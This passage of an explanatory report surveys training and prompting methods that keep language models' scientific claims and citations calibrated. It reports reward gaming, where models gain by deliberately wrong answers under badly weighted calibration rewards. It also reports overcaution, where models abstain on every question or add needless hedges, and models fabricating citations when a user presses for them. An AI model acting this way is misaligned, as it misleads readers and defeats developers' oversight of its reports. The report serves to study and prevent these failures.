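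The rate of factual errors was 58% lower for biographies and 40% lower for medical questions than with Llama-2-chat, which Meta had trained on human preferences. If Llama-2-chat made 25 errors in a biography of 100 claims, a 58% reduction would leave about 10.

The second scoring method needs no reference work, so it is easy to apply to new fields. But it rewards consistency, and a model can repeat a popular myth as consistently as a fact.

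Neither method was built to measure claim strength. If the tablet does work, a checker would mark "The tablet reduces migraine days" as true, and training would not favor the version with "may". A truth score could detect an overgeneralization only if the broader claim were false.

### Training for the reader's forecast

In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024), Neil Band and colleagues define a model as linguistically calibrated if people who read its answers can make calibrated forecasts from them. For example, across many answers, about 70% of the claims that readers consider 70% likely should be true.

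They trained Llama 2, also with 7 billion weights, in two stages. In the first, they fine-tuned it on paragraphs that included statements of confidence. To produce each paragraph, the model wrote several drafts on one question, and another model merged them into a single paragraph whose wording reflected how much the drafts agreed. If three of ten drafts gave the fern 240 chromosomes, the merged paragraph might read "I estimate a 30% chance that it has 240."

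The second stage was reinforcement learning. The model wrote a paragraph, and a language model simulating a reader used it to assign probabilities to possible answers to a related question. The model's reward rose with the probability the reader gave to the true answer. A confidently wrong paragraph therefore received a large penalty, and one that hedged everything received little reward because the reader learned nothing from it.

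The resulting answers were much better calibrated than those of models trained for factual accuracy, and about as accurate. The researchers trained on trivia, but the improvement carried over to scientific and biomedical questions and to biographies. This is good evidence that calibration can transfer to scientific subjects. However, those questions had short, settled answers, unlike a question about the migraine tablet. Real readers may also interpret a hedge differently from a simulated reader, since people disagree so much about what "unlikely" means.

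### Rewards for honest confidence

From 2025, researchers began to reward a model directly for stating its confidence honestly. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), by Mehul Damani and colleagues, introduced a method called RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model reasons about a question, gives an answer and states a confidence q between 0 and 1. Let a be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The reward is

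a − (q − a)².

The reward subtracts the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a right answer with full confidence receives a reward of 1, and a wrong answer with confidence q receives −q². A wrong answer with zero confidence therefore receives 0.

The Brier score is a *proper scoring rule*, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probability. To see why, let p be the model's actual chance of being right. The expected reward is

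p − [p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²] = p² − (q − p)².

Only the last term depends on the stated confidence, and it vanishes when q = p. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, the expected rewards are:

| Stated confidence | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 |
| 0.3 | 0.27 |
| 0.6 | 0.36 |
| 0.9 | 0.27 |
| 1.0 | 0.20 |

If the reward depended only on correctness, every row would be 0.60, and the model would have no incentive to report its confidence honestly. The formula also keeps the incentive to choose the answer most likely to be right. If the model reports its confidence honestly, an answer with probability p of being right earns p² on average, which is 0.36 when p is 60% and 0.09 when p is 30%.

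The logarithmic scoring rule is also proper, but adding it to the reward for correctness can reward deliberate errors more than honest attempts. It penalizes a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. If a model has an even chance of being right and reports 50% confidence, its expected reward is 0.5 + ln 0.5, or about −0.19. A deliberately wrong answer with a reported confidence of zero earns exactly 0. This is the higher expected reward whenever the model's chance of being right is below about 65%.

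*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* says the Brier score protects against this trick because it stays between 0 and 1. But a bounded penalty can still fail if it is weighted too heavily. If a developer doubled the Brier penalty to stress calibration, an honest answer with a 40% chance of being right would score 0.4 − 2 × 0.24 = −0.08 on average, and the deliberate error would again score higher. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) demonstrates such gaming on practical datasets.

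Damani and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on questions that require facts from two Wikipedia articles, sometimes with a necessary paragraph removed. After training for correctness alone, it got 63% of the test questions right and had an expected calibration error of 0.37. That error matches the 37% of questions it got wrong, so the model evidently claimed near-certainty every time. With RLCR, the calibration error fell to 0.03 and accuracy was almost the same, at 62%. On kinds of questions the model hadn't trained on, the calibration error fell from 0.46 to 0.21, a large improvement that still left stated confidence off by 21 points on average.

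*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reaches the same reward by averaging over risk thresholds like those of Kalai and colleagues. Their scoring can be rescaled so that at threshold t a right answer earns 1 − t and a wrong one loses t. A model that states confidence q would answer at every threshold below q. Adding up its rewards over those thresholds gives qa − q²/2, where a is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Twice this is 2qa − q², which is equivalent to RLCR's formula. The reward therefore gives equal weight to all levels of caution among readers. A model that maximizes it states one honest probability, and each reader can decide whether that is high enough to act on. Richard Jeffrey similarly recommended that scientists state probabilities and leave decisions to the people who use them.

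Later projects vary the procedure. *ConfTuner* (2025) applies the Brier score in ordinary fine-tuning. The model spreads its probability over tokens that stand for levels of confidence, and the loss is lowest when all the probability is on the level closest to the model's true chance of being right. *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses the confidence that a model expresses during its reasoning, and aims to improve calibration "without substantially sacrificing accuracy". *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* describes another 2026 method that attaches a confidence score to each sentence and rewards the score according to whether a judge finds the sentence factually correct. Scoring each sentence suits research summaries better, because a summary may contain one firm finding and one doubtful one.

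All these methods train a number for the model's chance of being right. They don't train the model to describe weak evidence. An RLCR-trained model could be perfectly calibrated and still write "reduces" where the paper has "may reduce". Well-calibrated numbers also don't guarantee well-calibrated hedges, since the same model can be better at one than the other. Claude Sonnet 4 was much better calibrated when researchers asked it to hedge than when they asked it for a percentage.

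### Rewards for supported citations

Rewards can also depend on whether a source supports what the model writes. An early example is DeepMind's GopherCite, which Jacob Menick and colleagues presented in 2022 in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*. They used human preferences to train a 280-billion-parameter model to support its answers with exact quotations from web pages. Human raters judged 80% of its answers to a set of factual questions to be high quality, and 67% of its answers to a set of open-ended ones. When the model declined to answer the third of questions it was least sure of, these figures rose to 90% and 80%. The team also warned that a source can support a false claim.

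Chengyu Huang and colleagues replaced the raters with automatic scores in 2024. They trained a version of Llama 2 with 7 billion weights, using separate rewards for correct content, citation recall and citation precision. It outperformed GPT-3.5 Turbo on the ALCE benchmark. Unlike a single score for a whole answer, separate rewards identify which sentence or citation went wrong.

SelfCite, from Yung-Sung Chuang and colleagues (2025), scores citations using the model's own probabilities, without raters or a separate judge. It removes the cited passage from the model's input and measures how much less likely the model's sentence becomes. It then keeps only the cited passage and checks that the sentence stays likely. A good citation is both necessary and sufficient for making the sentence likely. Training on these scores raised citation F1 by up to 5.3 points.

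An overclaim can pass this test. Suppose a model writes that the tablet reduces migraine days in adults and cites the trial of 120 women. The sentence becomes unlikely without the trial report and stays likely with only the trial report, because models often broaden findings in this way. The citation earns a high reward for showing where the sentence came from, even though the report doesn't support a claim about adults in general. The rewards in Huang's method have the same weakness if the judge is lenient, and a strict judge with the full paper would be expensive to run for the many judgements that training requires.

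### How much of this concerns science?

| Training | Main training material | Evidence from scientific subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Factual preferences (Tian and colleagues) | Biographies and medical questions | Fewer false claims about medicine |
| Readers' forecasts (Band and colleagues) | Trivia | Better calibration on science and biomedical questions |
| Brier reward (RLCR) | Encyclopedic questions and mathematics | A few science exam questions among the tests |
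| Citation rewards (Huang and colleagues) | General questions with retrieved passages | Some questions from experts in various fields |

None of these methods rewards a model for keeping a paper's scope or hedges. OpenScholar's team fine-tuned a small model on scientific literature to write cited answers. *RIGOURATE* comes closest to training on claim strength, but it trains a model to score overstated claims rather than to avoid writing them.

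A direct method would not be hard to design. A developer could give a model thousands of findings to rewrite and use a judge to estimate the change in certainty, δ, between each original and its rewrite. A reward of −|δ| would penalize dropping "may" as much as adding a needless doubt. The method would not require knowing whether a finding is true, because the judge would compare each rewrite only with its original. This makes it much easier to apply to unsettled science than RLCR is.

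The weak point of this training would be the judge. The one that Belem and colleagues used sometimes found a difference in certainty between equally certain texts. A model trained against such a judge would learn to avoid whatever triggered these errors, as well as real distortions. It could also earn a perfect score by copying the original sentence, so the developer would have to reward plain language or brevity too. The scope of claims would need a separate score. The model would also repeat any exaggeration in the original paper.

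### Side effects

A reward for caution can make a model too cautious. *KARL* describes an extreme case, in which models earned 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. Under these rewards, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above 50%. Early in training, a model gets many questions wrong, so it quickly learns to abstain. If the sampled responses to a hard question include wrong answers and abstentions but no right answers, training always favours abstention. Some models ended up abstaining on every question, so they could not learn which ones they could get right.

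The effect of rewarding a model for saying "I don't know" depends on the size of the reward. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) varied this reward and found that moderate values cut wrong answers significantly without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models. Some of the tests used competition mathematics, where a right answer is easy to recognise. A developer would find it harder to choose the reward for medical summaries, since the harm from a missing answer depends on who is asking.

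Corrections to the reward model can also overshoot. The method in *One Bias After Another* made reward models more willing to accept uncertainty when an answer was wrong, but it also increased their general preference for uncertain wording over direct wording. The increase was larger when the model was unsure, which limits the harm. Anthropic also suspects that training on a narrow rule can affect a model's broader behavior, though it presents this as its current understanding and not as an experimental result. Its example is that training Claude always to recommend professional help when someone discusses emotions might teach it that covering itself matters more than meeting the person's needs. A rule to attach "may" to every research finding could have the same effect.

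Rewarding accuracy can also lead a model to leave out detail. If the reward is the share of claims that are true, an answer with eight true claims out of ten scores 80%, and one with three out of three scores 100%. The safest report of the migraine trial would then be "Researchers tested a tablet for migraine." It contains no figure that could be wrong, but it omits the 12 weeks, the ages of the women and the size of the effect. In scientific writing these details limit a claim, so a model that drops them to avoid errors may overgeneralize. Developers can counter this by also rewarding the number of relevant true claims, as long as they don't reward length for its own sake.

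*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that reward models tend to favour longer responses over better ones, and that human raters may share this preference. It also lists as a problem that sycophancy, or telling raters what they already believe, can be rewarded. If a developer used AI reviewers' scores as a reward, the reviewers' preference for redundant qualifications would cause similar trouble.

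Developers therefore can't judge such training by the scores it optimizes. They need people, or at least a judge that played no part in the training, to compare what the model writes before and after training with the papers it describes. Those evaluators should look for both missing hedges and unnecessary ones.

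## Do prompts, settings and reference checks help?

Prompts and settings improve results with some models and tasks and worsen results with others. Checking references against a database is more dependable, but it can correct only the reference, not the claim it is cited for.

### Asking for accuracy

Peters and Chin-Yee tried three prompts in their study of how models broaden findings. The first asked for a summary. The second told the model to "take a deep breath" and work step by step, because an earlier study had found that this phrase produced the most accurate answers. The third told the model not to introduce any inaccuracies. The table shows how many summaries of 100 medical abstracts contained a generalized conclusion, compared with 20 of the abstracts themselves.

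| Model | Simple request | Step by step | Avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 37 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |

Overall, the odds of a generalized conclusion were 1.90 times as high with the accuracy prompt as with the simple one (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). The p-value of 0.020 was just below the study's corrected threshold of 0.025. The effect differed widely between models. DeepSeek broadened 29 abstracts after the simple request and 67 when told to avoid inaccuracies, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's count fell from 14 to 8. The step-by-step prompt had no significant effect overall, but DeepSeek's count rose by 22 and LLaMA 3.3's fell by 13.

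Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that the accuracy prompt may work like telling people not to think of a pink elephant, which makes them think of one. They stress that nobody has tested this in models. The prompt also never mentions scope, and a model may not treat a change of tense as an inaccuracy. That would explain why the prompt failed to help, but not why it did harm. If the prompt produced longer summaries, length could be part of the reason, because longer summaries have more chances to count as generalized.

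### Asking for the same certainty

Belem and colleagues added three instructions, one at a time, to their requests for paraphrases and news sentences: preserve the meaning, do not hallucinate, and preserve the degree of certainty. With all three, the share of paraphrases that changed a finding's certainty fell from 50.6% to 40.1%, averaged over five models. For news sentences, it fell from 64.3% to 41.9%.

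The first two instructions reduced increases and decreases in certainty about equally, so the models still raised certainty more often than they lowered it. Only the third removed most of that imbalance. In paraphrases, increases fell from 26.7% to 19.4% with all three instructions, while decreases fell only from about 24% to 21%. A user who wants each hedge preserved gains less from this balance than the average suggests, because overstating one claim doesn't make up for understating another.

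Some of the remaining 40% are probably false alarms, since the model judge reported a difference in 13% of the pairs designed to be equally certain. If its false-alarm rate was the same here and it detected about 95% of real changes, the true rate would be about one in three. Belem and colleagues added the instructions cumulatively, so their results don't show what the certainty instruction would do alone.

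### How both results can be true

The instruction in one study, "avoid inaccuracies", was less specific than the other's, "preserve the degree of certainty", because it didn't define what counts as inaccurate. But a general warning against errors doesn't always increase distortion, which did not rise when Belem and colleagues told models not to hallucinate. That result is some evidence against the pink-elephant explanation, although their prompt also told the models to preserve the meaning.

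The two studies also measured different things. If a model changes "the tablet may have reduced migraine days" to "the tablet reduced migraine days", Belem's judge should record an increase in certainty, but Peters and Chin-Yee's coders would not count a generalization, because the claim is still in the past tense. If the model changes "reduced" to "reduces", the coders would count a generalization, but the judge may record no difference. An instruction could therefore improve one score and worsen the other in the same text.

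The tasks and models also differed. Peters and Chin-Yee asked for summaries, which have to leave something out, while Belem and colleagues asked for single sentences. Llama 3.3 was the only model in both prompt tests, and Belem and colleagues report only the average effect of their prompts. Newer models may react differently. GPT-6-astra, for example, added needless doubts when Liao and colleagues asked it for a scientifically accurate paragraph.

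A more specific prompt would list the limits to keep on each claim: the patients, dose, comparison, duration, tense and hedges. Peters and Chin-Yee propose that developers add a hidden instruction to report results in the past tense. Neither study tested such a prompt. Belem and colleagues suggest showing the model examples of faithful rewrites, or having a second program compare each rewrite with its source and reject those that change the certainty. The second program seems more promising because it doesn't rely on the model to follow the instruction.

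### Temperature

Temperature controls how much chance enters into a model's choice of words. If a token has probability pᵢ at temperature 1, its probability at temperature T is

qᵢ = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T).

Suppose a model rewriting the migraine conclusion has only two options, "reduces" with a probability of 55% and "may reduce" with 45%. At a temperature of 0.7, the probabilities become about 57% and 43%. At 0, the model always chooses the likelier option, which researchers call greedy decoding, so "may" disappears from every rewrite. If the original probabilities were reversed, every rewrite would keep "may". Lowering the temperature therefore makes a model more consistent, but it makes the model more careful only if the cautious wording was already likelier.

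Peters and Chin-Yee report that the odds of a generalized conclusion were 76% lower at temperature 0 than at 0.7. If 50 of 100 summaries had generalized conclusions at 0.7, about 19 would at 0, a fall of 62%. They used temperature 0 for only 400 of the 4,300 abstract summaries, and they could not set the temperature for the five newer models, which they used through chat websites.

Belem and colleagues found that models distorted certainty more with greedy decoding than with the study's usual sampling, which used a temperature of 1 and left out the least likely tokens. Distortion was 9% to 20% higher, depending on the model, with the largest change in Llama 3.3. Most of the additional changes made the text more certain. They note that earlier studies had found less distortion of other kinds at low temperatures.

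The results may conflict partly because the two teams counted differently. Suppose a summary has five statements, each with a 10% chance of being written in the present tense instead of the past. At least one will be in the present tense in 41% of summaries (1 − 0.9⁵), and all of these summaries count as generalized. At temperature 0, the model always picks the more likely past tense, so none do. Temperature 0 has the opposite effect on a single news sentence whose most likely wording is already firm, because the model then picks the firm wording every time. This would account for both results, but neither team tested it.

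Peters and Chin-Yee advise users to consider temperature 0 for high-stakes summaries. Belem and colleagues' results are a reason not to extend that advice to rewriting. Most people who use a chat website can't change the temperature, but anyone who can should compare outputs at 0 and at a higher setting on their own task.

### Tying revisions to approved evidence

A stricter kind of prompt gives the model a fixed set of evidence and forbids it to go beyond that evidence. *Paper Pilot* (Jha, Chaudhary and Kulkarni, 2026) describes a system that applies this idea to a whole manuscript. The model labels each claim as a grounded fact, an inference, an assumption or a placeholder for missing evidence, and it may not quietly turn an assumption into a fact in a later revision. A human "manuscript owner" must approve the work at eight points, from the choice of topic to the final release.

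To test revision, they gave two OpenAI models three cautious paragraphs with the data behind them and asked for a version "more polished and compelling for a top-tier journal". They counted a revision as drifting if it added an unsupported number, a superlative or a promotional term, or if it removed a hedge.

| Model | Evidence rules | Revisions that drifted | Superlatives added | Hedges removed |
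|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | No | 30 of 30 | 54 | 96 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Yes | 19 of 30 | 0 | 29 |
| GPT-5.2 | No | 15 of 15 | 2 | 55 |
| GPT-5.2 | Yes | 9 of 15 | 0 | 11 |

The rules stopped the promotional language but not the loss of hedges. Jha and colleagues write that drift was roughly halved, but a fall from 100% to 60–63% is closer to two fifths. They call the test preliminary. They made up the paragraphs and data and used a condensed version of the rules. Repeated revisions of three paragraphs are weak evidence of how the rules would work on other papers. The scoring also doesn't count needless hedges.

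In their citation test, each model received four real papers and had to write about six subtopics, including two that the papers didn't cover, with a citation for each. Without the rules, GPT-5.2 fabricated 34 of its 135 citations, mostly by combining a real arXiv identifier with the wrong authors or year. GPT-4o-mini fabricated none but wrote uncited prose on all the uncovered subtopics. Under the rules, the two models fabricated none of their combined 168 citations and marked 88 of the 90 uncovered subtopics as lacking evidence. The comparison favours the rules somewhat, because only the models without them had permission to cite from memory. A researcher looking for unfamiliar papers would also need a search tool, since the rules confine the model to the papers supplied.

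A user can persuade a model to break such rules. In a further preliminary test, the researchers told the models that the editor would not accept placeholders and wanted real citations. GPT-4o-mini then supplied a fabricated or unapproved citation for 26 of 36 subtopics that the supplied papers did not cover, and GPT-5.2 did so for 2 of 24. A false instruction hidden among those papers had no effect on either model.

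### How a program checks a reference

A program can check a reference without relying on a model's memory. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, built such a procedure to score references written by models. For screening a manuscript, the steps would be these:

1. **Parse the reference.** The program separates the authors, title, journal, year, volume, pages and DOI (a permanent identifier for a publication). If it mistakes part of the title for the journal, a real reference may look false.
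2. **Query databases.** It searches by DOI if there is one and by title if not. Coverage depends on the field. DBLP, a computer science database, had 216 of 247 papers on artificial intelligence but only 22 of 250 on quantum computing.
3. **Match the fields.** The program first removes differences in capitals, accents and abbreviations. Rao and Callison-Burch needed 141 name variants for just 40 journals and conferences. It also has to accept every genuine version of a paper, because a preprint and the later article can have different years and DOIs.
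4. **Sort the mismatches.** A wrong page number alone is probably a slip. In Rao and Callison-Burch's data, when the authors or year were wrong, the journal and DOI usually were too, which suggests that the model had described a different paper.
5. **Send doubtful cases to a person.** The person can look at the journal's table of contents for that issue, search for the title elsewhere, or ask the author for a copy.

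The third step is the hardest to get right. Suppose a real paper is titled "Efficacy and safety in women with migraine: a randomised, placebo-controlled trial", and a model invents one with "men" in place of "women". Ten of the eleven words match, or 91%. Rao and Callison-Burch accepted title matches from 85% when they built their answer key. At that threshold, a checker that compared only titles, and did so by counting shared words, would accept the invented trial. A threshold of 95% would catch it but would also flag real papers whose titles the writer had copied with small mistakes.

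A model can help sort doubtful cases, but it isn't accurate enough to decide them alone. When a model judge classified fields that didn't match exactly, a human annotator agreed with 80% of its labels in a sample of 521. Many disagreements were about the type of publication or the difference between a preprint's DOI and the journal's.

### Why most alarms can be false

When fabricated references are rare, even a good checker will flag mostly real ones. Let π be the share of references that are fabricated, s the share of those that the checker flags, and f the share of real references that it flags by mistake. The share of flags that are correct is

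πs / (πs + (1 − π)f).

Rao and Callison-Burch's main look-up tool returned nothing for 10.8% of the versions of real publications they searched for. A checker that treated every empty result as a fabrication would therefore have a false-alarm rate of at least 10.8%. The table applies that rate and lower ones to 100,000 references, assuming the checker flags 95% of the fabricated ones. The first three rows use a fabrication rate of 0.3%, close to some estimates for published papers. The last row uses 30%, which is plausible for a model citing from memory.

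| Source of the references | False-alarm rate | Fabricated references flagged | Real references flagged | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published papers | 10.8% | 285 | 10,768 | 2.6% |
| Published papers | 1% | 285 | 997 | 22% |
| Published papers | 0.1% | 285 | 100 | 74% |
| A model's memory | 10.8% | 28,500 | 7,560 | 79% |

The same crude checker is therefore useful to an author who has just asked a chatbot for references, but would raise too many false alarms for a publisher screening every submission. Searching a second database helps only partly, because an obscure paper missing from one database is often missing from the other. False alarms are also more common in some fields than others. The tool found usable records for 97% of the versions of quantum computing papers but only 49% of those in medicine, where it could not get past many paywalls.

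At a false-alarm rate of 1%, a paper with 50 genuine references has about a 40% chance of at least one flag (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). If a repository or conference banned authors for a year on the basis of flags alone, it would punish many who had done nothing wrong. A fair rule would have a person check whether each flagged work is invented or is real but cited with a wrong detail. It would also let the authors reply before any ban, because even a confirmed fabrication doesn't by itself prove misconduct.

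### Correcting references to real papers

In their main experiment, Rao and Callison-Burch gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash the titles of 931 real papers, each with the names of one or two authors. With each model's search tool on, they asked for a complete entry in BibTeX, a standard format for references. The models got 83.6% of the fields right, but only 50.9% of the entries were entirely correct.

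| Papers | Fields correct | Entries entirely correct, by model |
|---|---|---|
| Much cited, 2010–2022 | 92.7% | 60–68% |
| Little cited, 2015–2025 | 82.0% | 43–50% |
| Recent, 2025–2026 | 65.0% | 23–39% |

The models used their search tools for 97% of the entries, so searching did not make up for their unfamiliarity with recent papers. Gemini did best on recent papers, with 83% of fields correct, compared with 57% for GPT-5 and 55% for Claude. Most errors were omissions. Across all papers, 10.1% of the fields were missing and 1.8% were fabricated. The scoring checked only the first author's surname. When the researchers required every surname, accuracy for the author field fell from about 91% to 80%. Because the researchers named a real paper in every request, the results do not show how often a model with search would invent one.

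They then tested clibib, a program that takes an identifier such as a DOI and returns the publisher's record without using a model. When the models first wrote an entry and then revised it against this record, 91.5% of the fields and 78.3% of the entries were correct. The revisions rarely introduced new errors (a regression rate of 0.8%). Clibib helped less when the models could call it while they were still searching, and the regression rate was 4.8%.

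The improvement may be somewhat smaller than it looks, because Rao and Callison-Burch also used clibib to build much of the answer key. An error in clibib's records could make a wrong entry count as right. They limited the problem by checking the records against DBLP for computer science and quantum computing and against PubMed for medicine, but had no such check for materials science.

CiteAudit, CheckIfExist and BibAgent also check references against databases. Rao and Callison-Burch describe CiteAudit as the first standardized benchmark for citation errors, though it covers only six fields. They report that such tools consistently reduce fabricated references and wrong details. But accuracy figures are hard to compare across studies, because researchers check different fields and define hallucinated citations differently.

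### What remains for the author

None of these checks shows that a cited paper supports the sentence citing it. If someone cites the migraine trial for the claim that the tablet works in men, every field of the reference will still match the database. Somebody has to open the paper, find the relevant result and compare its population, design and certainty with the sentence.

The author is the best person to do this because she knows which experiments she ran and why she chose "may". She also can't count on reviewers or publishers to catch her mistakes. Paper Pilot leaves the human author to decide whether the science is valid, the methods are adequate, the evidence is sufficient, and the manuscript should be released. Jha and colleagues let a model advise on these decisions but not approve anything.

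Software can shorten the work. Jha and colleagues had a program write their own arXiv references from the repository's records, so no model could alter a name or a year. A program that compares the drafts before and after a revision can list every deleted hedge and every new number, so the author needs to judge only those changes. Reading the sources takes longer, just over four hours for 50 references at five minutes each.

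The author also has to accept gaps in the evidence. If a model finds no trial of the tablet in men, pressing it for a citation may well produce a false one. She should drop the claim or write that nobody has tested the tablet in men.
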